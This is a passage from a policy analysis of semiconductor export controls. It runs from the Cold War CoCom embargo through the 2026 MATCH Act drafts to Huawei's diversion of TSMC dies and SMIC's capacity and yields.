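The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) estimated that the Western lead in chips had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years by 1985. It attributed this mostly to more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that Soviet buyers had obtained, legally and illegally. In one year of the early 1970s, illegal purchases included 99 diffusion furnaces, 30 crystal pullers and 10 mask aligners. Soviet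 agencies used front companies, false licence applications and independent traders. One West German involved, Richard Mueller, at one time ran more than 75 firms.

The Pentagon published this account to win support for stricter controls, so it had reason to stress how much the stolen equipment had helped. But its estimate of the remaining gap agrees with the CIA's figures for memory and microprocessors.

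### Embargo or Soviet planning?

In its 1985 study, the CIA gave nine reasons for the Soviet lag, and export controls were not among them. Central planners could not respond to changes in design, so new computers ran short of parts. Factory managers cared more about quotas than about quality and gained little by taking risks. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and separate institutes designed machines that factories had to redesign before making them. The Pentagon, which had more reason to credit the embargo, also traced Soviet dependence on Western technology mainly to the Soviet system.

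The best test is a factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, where the Soviet Union got nearly everything that an embargo would have denied it. A Japanese company built a complete plant there for plated-wire memory, a radiation-resistant computer memory, and supplied extensive documentation. The plant opened in December 1976 with a capacity of 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA reported that the equipment was sound and blamed poor Soviet metals. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year, so even full production would have left the Soviet Union with an ageing technology.

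The embargo probably mattered more for chips than for computers. In 1973 the Office of Economic Research found that the embargo had hindered Soviet attempts to buy equipment for integrated circuits, and that the Soviets had failed to buy a complete plant. The lead then shrank by half or more as foreign machines arrived, which suggests that Soviet management was not the whole explanation. The CIA also believed that turnkey factories or detailed production know-how could narrow a particular gap, at least for a time, much as Bucy's panel had argued.

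Soviet engineers could not copy a machine before IBM released it, so copying itself limited their progress. In the history thesis *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) argues that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap between Soviet and Western computing. In 1967 Washington began to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. Within months, Soviet leaders moved money from their own computer research to foreign licences and hardware. On this view, the partial opening made the Soviet Union more dependent than a full embargo would have.

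This is a historical parallel to the claim that selling China some chips would keep it reliant on American suppliers, but the timing is less clear-cut than Cappiello suggests. An essay on computer-museum.ru mentions a 1966 report in which the Soviet institute leading the project already praised System/360, and Holland dates the decision even earlier. The opening of 1967 may have reinforced a choice that Soviet officials were already making.

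The evidence suggests that Soviet planning and manufacturing caused most of the gap in complete computers, and that the embargo accounted for a larger share of the gap in chips than of the gap in computers. No one can put a reliable number on either share. The embargo also made catching up more expensive. In the late 1970s Moscow set aside about half a billion rubles a year, which the Pentagon valued at $1.4 billion, to obtain single examples of Western hardware and documents.

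### How the embargo wore out

Computers became harder to control as they became cheaper and more common. Companies outside the Communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The Pentagon estimated that smugglers may have been sending the Soviet bloc as many as 100 million integrated circuits a year. Personal computers put the same components in offices and homes, and manufacturers outside CoCom, in places such as Taiwan and Singapore, learned to make compatible machines. Sweden and Switzerland had long been alternative sources of some controlled goods, although both cooperated informally with CoCom.

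Disagreements among members also weakened the controls. In 1978 President Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the policy the next year, but a French company won the contract. French officials told OTA that members blocked each other's sales until they had a competing product. West Germans complained that Washington handled their requests to re-export American goods slowly and unpredictably. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). Soon afterwards, the United States angered its partners by trying to block equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

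The best-known violation became public in 1987. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, had sold large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had supplied the controllers. American officials said the shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. The extent of the harm is disputed, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. The machines resembled Bucy's keystone equipment, since a few of them could improve a whole production line. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years.

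By then the National Academies had tried to compare the costs and benefits of the controls. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, a report on the 1987 study, puts the cost to the United States at $9 billion or more a year through the effects on high-tech trade. According to the Los Angeles Times article *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the panel also cited Pentagon estimates of the benefits. The Pentagon estimated that free access to the controlled technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to keep up.

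Those figures put costs and benefits in the same range, but both are shaky. For the benefits, the Pentagon assumed that the United States must spend almost $15 to offset each dollar that the Soviet military saves. For the costs, the National Academies acknowledged that the control lists did not match the categories in trade statistics, so nobody could properly measure how the controls affected exports. An analyst who advised the panel also complained that, despite the 1979 Act, the Pentagon had stalled the delisting of goods that the Soviet Union could already get elsewhere.

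The strategic case for the controls weakened when the Soviet bloc began to break up. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traced the controls to NATO's decision in the early 1950s to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger forces with better technology. On 1 May 1990, the United States proposed changes to CoCom. In June the members agreed to replace the industrial list with a much shorter "core list", which took effect in 1991. They abolished CoCom on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in July 1996. It had more members and focused on the spread of weapons, according to Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*.

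### What carries over to AI chips

The idea of keystone equipment applies well to AI hardware, because allied toolmakers supply several such machines. Some are also harder to smuggle than the furnaces and mask aligners of the 1970s. An EUV lithography machine fills many shipping containers and needs engineers from its maker to install it. Bucy's ranking also supports controls on servicing and training, since visiting engineers pass on know-how that buyers would not get from the machine alone.

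His low ranking of product sales fits AI chips less well. The panel mainly asked whether buyers would learn from a product how to make more, but an imported AI chip is valuable for the computing it does, even if the buyer never learns to make one. The panel's test of what a product can do would justify some control. Developers train large models on many thousands of chips at once, so quantity matters more than it did for mainframes, and CoCom's quantity caps are a closer precedent than its outright bans.

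The Soviet lag in microelectronics is a poor forecast of how far controls will set China back. Chinese chip companies compete for commercial customers, and the country's large electronics industry lets them produce in high volume, which exposes faults in production. American manufacturers told the CIA that volume explained much of their high yields. The Soviet Union made perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth as many microprocessors as the rest of the world. If weaknesses such as low volume and a lack of commercial competition caused most of the Soviet lag, the same controls should hold China back less.

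The allies can also no longer veto each other's exports. In CoCom the United States could stop a Japanese or Dutch sale by withholding its agreement. Each Wassenaar member decides its own licences, and Russia, which is a member, can block additions to the shared control lists. The United States therefore has to negotiate chip controls with each ally, which helps explain its recurring friction with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking tools.

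## Chipmaking tools: lithography limits and the MATCH Act

Foundries and memory makers buy much of their equipment from the same few companies. A country that cannot buy new tools will therefore struggle to expand its output of both logic dies and HBM, whichever limits AI hardware output at the time. Tool controls act slowly, though, because existing factories keep working.

The United States and its allies have restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China since 2019, starting with the most advanced lithography machines. In 2026 Congress took up the MATCH Act, which would push allied governments to adopt US limits and extend US law to their companies if those governments refused.

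### Why EUV has one supplier

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive film on the wafer. The finest lines it can print in one exposure depend on the light and the optics:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25.

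Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their theoretical resolution limit is 36 nm, and in practice they reach about 38 nm. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light with a numerical aperture of 0.33, and ASML rates their resolution at 13 nm.

A newcomer to EUV lithography would have to match ASML's suppliers as well as ASML. Air and glass absorb the 13.5 nm light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, which Zeiss makes in Germany. To produce the light, a laser hits some 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed this light source. Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped pay for ASML's work by buying shares in the company in 2012. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV machine to market.

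### How older machines make 7 nm-class chips

The densest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip has lines about 40 nm apart, roughly half the spacing that an immersion machine can print in one exposure. Chipmakers get around this with multi-patterning, which builds one layer in several passes. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way, and SMIC does so now. One common method, self-aligned double patterning, goes as follows:

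1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines 80 nm apart, which is within its range.
2. A deposition tool coats the lines with a thin film, including their sides.
3. An etching tool strips the film from the flat surfaces and leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two walls remain where each line stood, so the walls are 40 nm apart.
5. The walls serve as a stencil for etching the layer below.
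6. One or more further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a break.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the walls halves the spacing again. For less regular patterns, engineers split the design between two masks and print one after the other. The second pattern has to line up almost perfectly with the first. If it lands 3 nm off, a 20 nm gap shrinks to 17 nm on one side of a line and grows to 23 nm on the other, which can ruin the circuit. Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine lines up successive patterns, and export rules use it to separate the better immersion machines from the rest.

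Extra passes take machine time and create more chances for defects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an immersion machine can make 5,000 passes a day, that a wafer holds 60 dies, and that each pass leaves 99.5% of the dies intact.

| Immersion passes per wafer | Wafers per day | Yield | Working dies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 88% | about 10,600 |
| 50 | 100 | 78% | about 4,700 |
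| 100 | 50 | 61% | about 1,800 |

Doubling the number of passes more than halves the output of working dies, because the machine finishes half as many wafers and each wafer has fewer working dies. A government can partly make up for this by buying more machines and accepting higher costs. So the number of immersion machines in China matters, as well as its lack of EUV.

Multi-patterning also shifts work to deposition and etching. Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in both fields, but so are China's largest toolmakers, Naura and AMEC. A country that replaces EUV with many DUV passes therefore relies more on tools it has a better chance of making itself.

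### The controls from 2019 to 2024

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. American officials looked into blocking the sale under US law, but American parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value, the threshold then in force. They pressed the Dutch government instead, and it let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019. Later measures also covered much less advanced tools.

| Date | Government | Main measure on tools |
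|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for tools and American engineers' help at Chinese plants making logic at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, or NAND flash memory with 128 or more layers |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later |
| October 2023 | United States | Limits on somewhat older immersion machines bound for advanced plants, even if they hold very little American content |
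| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences for two of those older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls on 24 more types of tool, 140 additions to the Entity List and a wider foreign direct product rule |

American service engineers left some Chinese plants within days of the October 2022 rule. The rule restricted foreign competitors much less, and for most of the following year Tokyo Electron and ASML could still sell types of equipment in China that their American rivals could not.

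The December 2024 rule extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made tools. By then Washington had claimed the power to regulate many of its allies' sales, but the rule exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, the two most important allies for these controls.

### Stockpiles and gaps

Chinese companies responded by buying heavily. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put spending on chipmaking equipment in China at $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024, about 42% of the world total. These figures include spending by foreign-owned plants and purchases of Chinese-made tools. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2025 that the five largest foreign toolmakers had $38 billion of sales to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first three quarters of 2024 were to China.

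Much of this equipment went to plants for older chips, and buyers had commercial reasons to expand, so the totals overstate stockpiling for AI. But immersion machines can be used in many kinds of plant. A stockpile of them also isn't used up the way a stockpile of chips is, because each machine can produce wafers for many years if its owner can get parts and repairs.

The rules also left gaps in four places:

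- **Named firms and sites.** A licence requirement for one company or plant may not cover its neighbour. SemiAnalysis described a bridge in Shanghai that carries wafers between a restricted SMIC building and an unrestricted one. In September 2025 BIS extended its listings to majority-owned subsidiaries, but it suspended the change for a year that November as part of a truce with Beijing.
- **Older immersion machines.** Several models with poorer overlay remained easier to buy, even though repeated exposures can make them useful for advanced chips.
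- **Parts.** Chinese toolmakers need lasers, optics, power supplies and ceramic components. US suppliers faced stricter limits on these sales than many Japanese and European ones did.
- **Servicing.** American engineers needed permission to support advanced Chinese plants, while foreign colleagues could often continue under their own governments' rules.

BIS can close a gap without months of rulemaking by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, notifying it that a particular sale now needs a licence. In April 2026 it reportedly used such letters to restrict shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. The letters bind only the companies that receive them, so a letter to an American toolmaker does not stop a Japanese competitor from taking the order.

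### What the MATCH Act would do

Drafters changed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act considerably during 2026. The original text, drafted in March, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026). In April, Representative Baumgartner of Washington State offered a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June, Baumgartner proposed adding a third version to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

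| | March | April | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool is a chokepoint if no country of concern makes, in high volume, an equal to | the global market leader's product, as of enactment | the global market leader's product | the products of US and allied suppliers |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| One extension of up to | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Sales to the most sensitive plants | denial | presumption of denial | presumption of denial |
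| Servicing at those plants | denial | licence required | licence required |

In all three House versions, whether a tool counts as a chokepoint depends on whether China can replace it, regardless of whether the tool is in short supply. In effect, the drafters adopted the rule of targeting whatever takes longest to replace. Their test has two parts, and a tool remains a chokepoint until China meets both. A Chinese machine that sells in large numbers but performs worse than ASML's would not be enough, nor would an excellent prototype.

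One summary of the Senate version describes a different test, based on whether Chinese suppliers can meet 75% of China's own demand. That figure appears in none of the House texts. If Chinese firms made enough mediocre etching tools to fill 80% of domestic orders, a 75% test would release that type of tool from control, while the House test would keep it covered until the quality of the Chinese tools caught up. The House test also requires officials to judge what counts as "comparable", which leaves toolmakers and security agencies much room to disagree.

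The March draft tied its assessment of Chinese products to the date the Act became law, so a tool that China learned to make in 2028 would have stayed on the list. The April version drops that date and calls for annual reviews, so officials could remove tools as Chinese substitutes appeared. It still sets a minimum list that reviews could not shorten. In March that list explicitly included every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay", as well as tools for etching and filling the vertical connections through silicon that HBM needs. The later versions rely on existing export control categories but remove one technical limit from the category for older lithography machines.

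The opening findings of the March bill name fifteen companies. Five make chips or have them made: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The other ten are toolmakers and equipment suppliers, including Naura, AMEC and the lithography company SMEE. The findings have no legal force of their own, but the bill's binding definitions cover largely the same companies. Under those definitions, the bill would restrict sales to any plant that Huawei or Hua Hong owns, and to any Chinese toolmaker.

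By April, the MATCH Act no longer included a list of named companies. SMIC, CXMT and YMTC remain covered through a reference to an earlier defence act, as is every Chinese toolmaker. Huawei and Hua Hong are no longer named, so their plants would fall under the strictest rules mainly if they made advanced chips. This matters for Hua Hong because most of its business is in older types of chip.

Every version of the MATCH Act exempts existing plants in China that belong to companies from outside the countries of concern. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own such plants. A plant sold to a Chinese buyer would lose the exemption.

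### What follows if an ally refuses

Under the April text, American officials would have 90 days to identify the chokepoint tools and the key plants. They would start talks with allied governments immediately and report their progress to Congress after 120 days. By day 240 they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted equivalent controls, or give Congress a list of those that had not.

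The Commerce Department would then have to extend American controls to tools from the countries on the list. It could claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine directly, since the bill covers goods with any American content. It could also restrict how foreign toolmakers use American components. ASML gets many of its DUV light sources from Cymer in San Diego, so the department could forbid ASML to put them in machines bound for China. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, makes similar light sources, which is one reason the bill depends on Japan's cooperation as well as the Netherlands'.

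Servicing would also need an American licence. It would include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process. If an ally later adopted matching rules, the United States could lift its own controls on that country's exports. If it then found that the ally had weakened those rules, it would have 60 days to restore the controls.

A clause in the April and June versions complicates this scheme by stating that the Act does not direct officials to adopt unilateral controls where an ally's rules lack the same practical effect. American toolmakers want that protection so that they do not lose Chinese customers to foreign competitors. But if Washington could not enforce its rules abroad, the clause might give officials a reason to leave American companies unrestricted as well.

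The extra time is also a concession. If the Act became law at the start of 2027, the deadline in the April version would fall in late August, or late October with the full extension, compared with the end of May in the March version. Before granting an extension, officials must certify that it serves national security despite the risk of further Chinese stockpiling. They have reason to expect such stockpiling, given ASML's order books in 2023 and 2024.

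### The chip bills in the annual defence bill

Supporters attached the MATCH Act and two related bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, because Congress nearly always passes that bill. The AI Overwatch Act would tighten limits on sales of the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms that reveal whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

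In July all three measures were expected in the Senate's main package of amendments, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Support grew in the autumn. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson describing a growing consensus in Congress after a spying scandal. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal adds that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and equivalent chips to China for at least 18 months.

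Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) from the Dutch technology news site IO+. On 8 December House Republicans published the text of the defence bill. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, reported that the bill would cap total shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States. The Commerce Department would also have to refuse every licence to sell the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and other countries of concern.

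These provisions have the same aim as the AI Overwatch Act, but RIA's short account mentions neither tools nor chip tracking, so it is unclear whether the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act survived the negotiations. The defence bill still needed votes in both chambers. If the chip limits pass without the MATCH Act, Congress will have restricted the finished chips that American companies sell and postponed the harder argument with allies over the machines that make them.

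### Are tools the strongest lever?

McGuire bases the case for controlling tools on how long China would need to replace them. Controls on parts and servicing would strengthen that case by making tool controls reduce output sooner. Tool controls alone leave China the full output of every machine it has already bought, but without parts and servicing, those machines produce less as lasers wear out, overlay drifts and yields fall.

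The main uncertainty is how fast this would happen. Chinese plants have stocks of spare parts, years of experience with the machines and local engineers trained by the toolmakers. They can also strip some machines for parts to repair others. No one has ever cut off all foreign servicing across China's advanced plants, so predictions that yields would collapse rest more on engineering judgement than on evidence. A gradual loss seems more likely than a sudden one, because owners would move scarce parts to the most valuable production lines first.

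Allied governments object to the bill's method as much as to its aim. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The Dutch government holds that the Netherlands alone should decide what Dutch companies export. Its trade minister planned to spend two days in Washington in December lobbying against the bill, and the EU's trade commissioner said that allies should agree on export limits through consultation.

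The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese customers recently accounted for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue. Toolmakers argue that such sales help pay for the research that keeps them ahead. The argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for ASML while TSMC's chairman complains of waiting for its machines, because other customers could take up some of the lost demand for lithography. They would be less likely to replace Chinese orders for tools that make older chips.

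The most serious objection is that cutting off foreign servicing would give Chinese chipmakers that still buy foreign tools a strong reason to switch to domestic ones, which are already gaining market share in China. To counter this, the MATCH Act would restrict the parts that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. That could slow Naura and AMEC for some years, but it would also create demand for Chinese-made parts.

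The balance probably differs from one tool to another. Denying China EUV machines does little to increase substitution, because China is already trying as hard as it can to build its own and has no foreign supply to fall back on. For etching and deposition tools, where Chinese products are closer to competitive, a broad ban could speed up foreign suppliers' loss of the market it is meant to control. Immersion DUV lies in between. China depends heavily on ASML's machines but already owns hundreds of them, so a ban on new sales would do less than it would have done in 2022, and much of the remaining leverage comes from parts and servicing. Washington most needs Dutch help with these, because ASML knows where each machine is, what condition it is in and which parts it will need next.

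## Contract fabrication: Huawei's TSMC dies and SMIC's expansion

A chip designer without a good domestic foundry can order its dies abroad, usually from TSMC for leading AI chips. In 2020 BIS tried to close this route to Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. The agency extended the foreign direct product rule to any firm that used American technology to make Huawei's chips, according to the Congressional Research Service. TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei that September, Taiwan News reports. Huawei still obtained about 2.9 million TSMC dies for its Ascend AI chips, which kept production going while SMIC learned to make such dies in volume.

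### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

The orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with the cryptocurrency hardware supplier Bitmain. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote in a letter to BIS that Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million of wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denies any connection with the affair and says it gave TSMC evidence of this, according to Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

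TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, exposed the arrangement in October 2024 when it found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. A year later it found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The teardowns are strong evidence that TSMC made the dies. The evidence against Sophgo is less direct and comes from unnamed sources quoted by The Japan Times (2025), who said the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B.

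The figure of 2.9 million dies comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND also estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of the Sophgo design. The 2.9 million figure is consistent with Huawei's Ascend shipments, which Patel and colleagues put at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. The chips shipped over the two years needed about two million dies, so TSMC's dies could have supplied them all, even after packaging losses. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by mid-2026.

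TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the first teardown. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers chips at 7 nm or better that could be used for AI. In January 2025 BIS added 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. In May BIS declared that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls, and warned that using the chips would also be a violation.

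TSMC itself could be fined $1 billion or more. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of an unauthorised sale, which would be $1 billion for $500 million of wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. The closest precedent was much milder. The disk drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In August 2026, nearly two years after the discovery, the House committee still described TSMC's penalty as a possibility.

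### The January 2025 foundry rule

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had warned foundries that a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably needed a licence, whatever the customer said about its performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this did not work. Some chips with fewer transistors still exceed the legal performance limits. A customer can also order a die just under the threshold and hire another company to package it into something more powerful. Contracts can forbid a foundry to examine the customer's design files, and performance is hard to judge from those files anyway.

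Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on a 7 nm process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm² of silicon. At the same density, Huawei's 665 mm² Ascend die would have about 44 billion, too few to trigger the warning.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that any logic die made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip, which under the original rule needed a licence for export to any country. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

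1. **A trusted designer.** BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Others can count as "authorized" if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and let the foundry report their orders to BIS every quarter. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has also had to apply for full approval, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it applies.
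2. **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the die outside China and other arms-embargoed countries and attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
3. **Packaging by an approved firm.** One of 24 listed companies, including ASE, Amkor and TSMC, makes a similar attestation.

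BIS chose these tests because manufacturers can check them. A foundry knows which process it used and can work out the transistor count with the packaging firm. The count covers the whole package, so a customer can't lower it by splitting a large design into several small dies. Sophgo could not have qualified as a trusted designer, and its die alone would have exceeded 30 billion transistors. If this rule had applied in 2023, TSMC would have needed a licence to fill the order.

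### What the rule misses

The rule is weakest when a customer hides its owners, because a careful front company could pass the required checks. Foundries must complete a vetting form for each authorized designer, with questions such as whether anyone in the deal appears to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination.

The rule also does little about chips that help Huawei without being AI chips. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that shell companies were still ordering networking chips and data centre processors for Huawei from TSMC, some of them on its 5 nm process. They offered no teardown to support this, but if they are right, each such order leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend dies. The phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi also free SMIC capacity, legally, by having their processors made at TSMC.

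For more than a year, it was also unclear whether the rule was still binding. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that this had left the foundry rule without force and reopened the route Huawei had used. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, asked BIS to settle the question but wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. Neither letter identified a diversion resulting from the gap.

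The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption about advanced dies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. Korean trade journalist 이형두 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS sharply cut back the approved-packager route to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries. The change also affects Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms.

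The November rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it drops the worldwide requirement. A front company in another country may therefore still be able to obtain the chips if its Chinese ownership is well hidden.

### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's own factories

While Washington was cutting off access to TSMC, SMIC was expanding with the immersion DUV machines it could still buy. Patel and colleagues estimated that its capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative, but 60,000 wafers a month is just over a third of what TSMC makes at 3 nm alone.

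SMIC's yields were poor, especially for dies as large as Huawei's Ascend dies. SMIC made more money from small phone processors, so it gave Ascend only a small share of its advanced production lines.

Huawei is also building its own factories. SemiAnalysis estimated that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, raised $2.8 billion. Patel and colleagues cited reports that the new factories together might outproduce SMIC by 2026, but Epoch AI still treats SMIC as Huawei's manufacturing partner in its 2026 analysis. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government had left several of these factories off the Entity List, so they faced looser controls than Huawei.

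### Why Huawei moved to smaller dies

The Ascend 910C of 2025 had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks that yield is the likely reason, because Huawei was running out of TSMC dies and had to rely on SMIC. If defects fall at random across a wafer and any defect ruins a die, then:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

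As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that SMIC gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. That implies about 0.26 defects per cm². The table applies this rate to both Ascend dies and, for comparison, shows a cleaner process with 0.10 defects per cm². The number of dies per wafer comes from a standard approximation that allows for waste at the edge.

| Defects per cm² | Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Two-die chips per wafer |
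|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| 0.26 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 665 mm² | 80 | 51% | 41 | 21 |
| 0.10 | 400 mm² | 143 | 67% | 96 | 48 |

At the higher defect rate, the smaller design yields three and a half times as many working chips per wafer. Each chip has 40% less silicon, but the total area of working silicon more than doubles. At the lower defect rate, that area grows by only about 40%, so customers of a foundry like TSMC have much less reason to shrink their dies.

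SMIC's real yields are probably better than the formula's estimates, because designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die. The 70% starting point is also an assumption, and the Ascend 950 uses a newer SMIC process that may produce more defects. But the comparison between the two sizes holds unless SMIC's defect rate is very low.

### From fewer chips to weaker chips

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many wafers Huawei needs. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, of which 1.07 million are 950s and 430,000 are older 910Cs. If a fifth of packages fail, making the 950s takes about 4,500 wafers a month at the yields above. The 910Cs would add about 6,300 if SMIC had to make all their dies. The total is under a fifth of the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC.

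Phone processors and other Chinese AI chips compete for those wafers, and only some of SMIC's lines can run the newest process. Still, the margin is wide enough to suggest that HBM now limits output, rather than wafers. Patel and colleagues went further and forecast that SMIC could supply logic dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026. At an 18% yield, that would take nearly every advanced wafer they expected SMIC to make, so the forecast depends on better yields than Epoch AI's illustration implies.

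The ban on making Huawei's chips abroad therefore reduced Huawei's output most before SMIC expanded. Patel and colleagues judged that Ascend output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. By that judgment, the control was aimed at the right stage, but Sophgo's orders cancelled much of its effect. Huawei already had the dies when BIS wrote a rule that would have stopped those orders. By the end of 2025, SMIC had enough capacity that another such shipment would have added few chips. China's negotiators seem to have shared this view. According to Patel and colleagues, they asked for looser limits on HBM in the 2025 trade talks but not for more access to TSMC.

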